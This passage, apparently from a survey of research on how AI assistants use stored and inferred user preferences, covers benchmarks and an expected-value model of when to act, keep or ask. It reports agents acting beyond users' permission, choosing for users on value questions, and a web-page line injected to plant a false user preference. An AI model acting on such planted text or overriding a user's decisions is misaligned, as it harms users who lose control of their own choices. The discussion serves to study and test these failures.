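Models also apply stored preferences in the wrong setting. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) had ten models write formal messages for users whose stored preferences included jokes, emojis and nicknames. Gemini 3 Pro applied 86% of the preferences it should have left out, and GPT-5.2 applied 41%. One model began a loan application by addressing the bank officer as "Financial Wizard". Telling Gemini 3 Pro to use only suitable preferences cut its 86% figure to 13% and barely reduced its use of suitable ones, which makes much of this problem easy to fix.

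In the generator and loan examples, the users' wishes haven't changed. A test of outdated preferences should therefore include some requests that the original preference was never meant to cover, or it will count preferences applied too broadly as outdated ones.

### Relying on what the assistant infers

Assistants that act on their own guesses tend to act too soon or do too much. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as personal agents that could read a fictional person's messages, calendar and files and decide whether to help without being asked. Twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses and accepted 73% of those from the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Of the responses they rejected, 61% came too early or went further than the evidence or the user's permission allowed. In only about 6%, the model did nothing when help was needed.

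The two best models took no action in about 30% of cases. Qwen3.8-27B almost always acted, so the annotators never marked it down for inaction, but they accepted only 55% of its responses. A low rate of missed opportunities can therefore mean that a model acts too often.

Exactly how often models act too early depends on the test. Pei and colleagues deliberately included moments when it was too soon to help, and a test with fewer of them would produce fewer premature actions. Each response also had only one annotator, who had to guess what a fictional person would accept. The study's scale of actions is still useful because it distinguishes observing, drawing the user's attention to something, preparing an action and carrying it out. Ruth's assistant could mention the noon class or draft a booking for her to approve, and a test that records only "booked" or "didn't book" would miss both.

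Overconfidence may be part of the reason. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that leading models systematically failed to distinguish when a user's stated preferences determine an action from when they don't. An agent built on such a model could do something the user never authorised and describe it as what the user wanted.

This is more serious when the right answer depends on the user's values, as it did in twenty of Cahyono's questions, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance. With only neutral facts in memory, the models chose for the user, without explaining the trade-off, in at most 3% of answers. With the stored preference for short answers, this rose to 38% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 33% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. In one answer, the model told a parent of two young children to take the train to Edinburgh instead of flying, partly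 to reduce their carbon footprint, which the parent may not have cared about.

An assistant can also act on a preference that didn't come from the user. Cahyono added a visible line to a web page telling AI assistants that the reader wanted very short answers and no warnings. After summarising the page, both models saved this as the user's wish every time, and later chose for the user in 80% and 95% of answers to the value questions. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 never did so after reading the same page. A tester should therefore check where a stored wish came from before counting it as something the user said.

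*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) measured six related behaviours, including whether assistants ask clarifying questions, leave important decisions to the user and avoid manipulating the user's values. The assistants gave low to moderate support to users' agency. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation, so a single average would have hidden their main weakness. These models are now more than a year old.

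### Whether assistants ask at the right time

A question is useful only if the answer could change what the assistant does. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, built pairs of tasks around this idea. For example, a group is choosing an apartment and one person's preference between two options is unknown. In one version, the same apartment is best either way, so the model should choose it without asking. In the other, the best apartment depends on the missing preference, so the model should ask. Other pairs tested whether a model could tell when a request was impossible and needed a compromise.

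GPT-6 Astra made the right decision on 92.6% of 4,320 tasks. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on tasks where it already had enough information to act. It failed on 14% of those tasks, but on fewer than 1% of the tasks where it should have asked or proposed a compromise.

The results depend partly on how the task is worded. On a separate set of pairs, GPT-6 Astra got both halves right 77% of the time, and 98% of the time when the prompt specified what the answer had to contain. A tester who tries only one prompt may mistake a problem with the instructions for a tendency of the model.

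These models hesitated too much over tidy puzzles, while the models in *HALO* offered unrequested help too readily. The same assistant could have both faults, so a test needs both requests it should carry out immediately and moments when it should wait.

How often a user wants to be consulted can change. After an assistant sends a message too early, for example, its user may want to approve every message from then on. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, tested whether assistants learn such preferences from users' reactions over 99 sessions. The four simulated users, modelled on characters from two American sitcoms, each changed five preferences during the test.

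When preferences changed, models without memory chose the right behaviour both before and after the change 11% of the time. The best memory system raised this to 25%, and telling the models the current preference raised it to 98%. A model that always behaves the same way must score zero, because the right behaviour changes. Random guessing would be right both times in roughly 20% of cases, if these preferences were typical of the whole test. The best memory system was therefore little better than guessing, and for now it is much safer to let users set how often they want to be asked.

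According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), clarifying questions can also make people feel better understood and more willing to accept an answer that still has unresolved problems. So a tester should judge a question by what the assistant does next rather than by how much the user liked the conversation.

### When to act, keep or ask

A simple calculation shows when a question is worth asking. In the earlier example of 200 wishes, a predicted change had a 40% chance of being right. Suppose that acting on the prediction gains 10 points when it is right and loses 10 when it is wrong, both compared with keeping to the stated wish. Asking costs 1 point and gets a correct answer. The expected results are

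acting: 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2

keeping to the stated wish: 0

asking: 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3.

Asking is best because it gains the 10 points when the wish has changed and avoids the loss when it hasn't. The answer depends on the forecast:

| Chance that the predicted change is right | Act | Keep | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −9 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 40% | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| 95% | 9 | 0 | 8.5 |

With these numbers, asking is best whenever the chance is between 10% and 90%. In general, asking beats keeping when the chance is above

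cost of asking ÷ gain from a right change,

and acting beats asking when it is above

1 − (cost of asking ÷ loss from a wrong change).

If a wrong change does irreversible harm and loses 100 points instead of 10, the assistant should ask unless it is more than 99% sure. If Ruth can undo a wrong booking with one tap, so that it loses only half a point, the assistant scores an average of 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 3.7 points by acting when it is 40% sure, which is better than asking.

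Following the stated wish can be the irreversible choice. If Ruth has asked for a non-refundable pass, she can't undo the purchase. The gain from a right change then includes avoiding that loss. If the gain were 100 points, asking her would be worthwhile whenever the chance that a change is right was above 1%.

Asking becomes less worthwhile the more often the assistant does it. With a fixed penalty of 1 point per question, the assistant should ask about all 200 wishes in the earlier example, because even among those it expected to stay the same, 13% changed. But no user would put up with 200 questions. If the penalty is instead 1 point for the first question in a week, 2 for the second and so on, the fourth question gains nothing on average when the chance that the wish has changed is 40%. Repeating a question is even less worthwhile. Once Ruth has confirmed that she wants 6 a.m., the chance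 that she has changed her mind may be only 2%, and asking again would lose 0.8 points on average.

A question can also stop people from finishing what they set out to do. In Yang's experiment, asking first reduced the share of people who sent a letter by 28 percentage points. If asking Ruth had a 28% chance of leaving a task she wanted done unfinished, and that lost 10 points, asking would be worth about 0.2 points instead of 3. A 28% chance is probably too pessimistic for a gym booking, and some of Yang's participants may have had good reason to stop.

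The user's answer may be wrong as well. If the assistant asks in January about April, Ruth has to forecast her own wishes. Suppose her answer is right 80% of the time, whether or not her wish will change. Asking is then worth

0.4 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.6 × 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1.

If she is right only 70% of the time, it is worth nothing. It would be better to ask her closer to the time, when she knows more.

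Poor calibration does the most damage when it makes the assistant so confident that it acts without asking. If the assistant assigns a 95% chance to a change but such forecasts are right only 60% of the time, it will act and gain 2 points on average, when asking would have gained 5. If it assigns a 40% chance when the true figure is 60%, it will ask, which is still the best choice.

In *Vision*, a paper without an experiment, An, Xuan and colleagues (2026) argue that an assistant needs more than the probability. A 40% chance might come from Ruth's own erratic record or from the behaviour of other gym members. The source doesn't affect a single decision if the forecast is well calibrated, but it matters over a longer period. The assistant can learn something lasting from Ruth's answer if it knows little about her, but not if she simply likes variety. In the second case, An and colleagues suggest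 that the assistant stop asking and choose something easy to reverse.

The assistant can also wait. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) treats silence as an option with its own value, since more information may arrive. Suppose Ruth's shift pattern for April comes out next week and will show whether her wish has changed. If the delay reduces the benefit by 2 points when her wish has changed, waiting is worth 0.4 × 8 = 3.2, slightly more than asking now.

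A tester can use these calculations to check an assistant's judgement by changing one detail at a time. The assistant should be more likely to ask if the booking is non-refundable, and less likely if it has already asked three questions that day. If it behaves the same way in every version, it is acting out of habit and not weighing the consequences.

### The right to decide

The calculation leaves out whether the assistant is entitled to act. At 95%, it favours changing Ruth's booking without telling her. She might object to that even if she would have chosen noon herself, because it is her booking. A tester could subtract points for acting without permission, but a large enough gain would always outweigh them. Ruling out the change unless Ruth has allowed it better reflects the idea that she has a right to decide.

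Users differ in how much they let an assistant do without asking. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, treat the control a user wants to keep as a separate preference, such as always being asked before purchases over $50. If a user has set that limit, the assistant should ask before a $60 purchase without reconsidering whether it needs to.

Someone also has to decide whether the points reflect Ruth's view in January or in April, since she may change her mind about how bad a wasted pass is. An assistant that earns points for correct predictions could also earn them by persuading her to want what it predicted.

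After Ruth has heard the forecast and rejected it, she may still be likely to change her mind, and the calculation could favour overriding her. To test whether an assistant respects her answer, the tester can raise the forecast from 60% to 99% after she has said no. The assistant may have reason to mention the new figure once, but it should still buy the pass she asked for.
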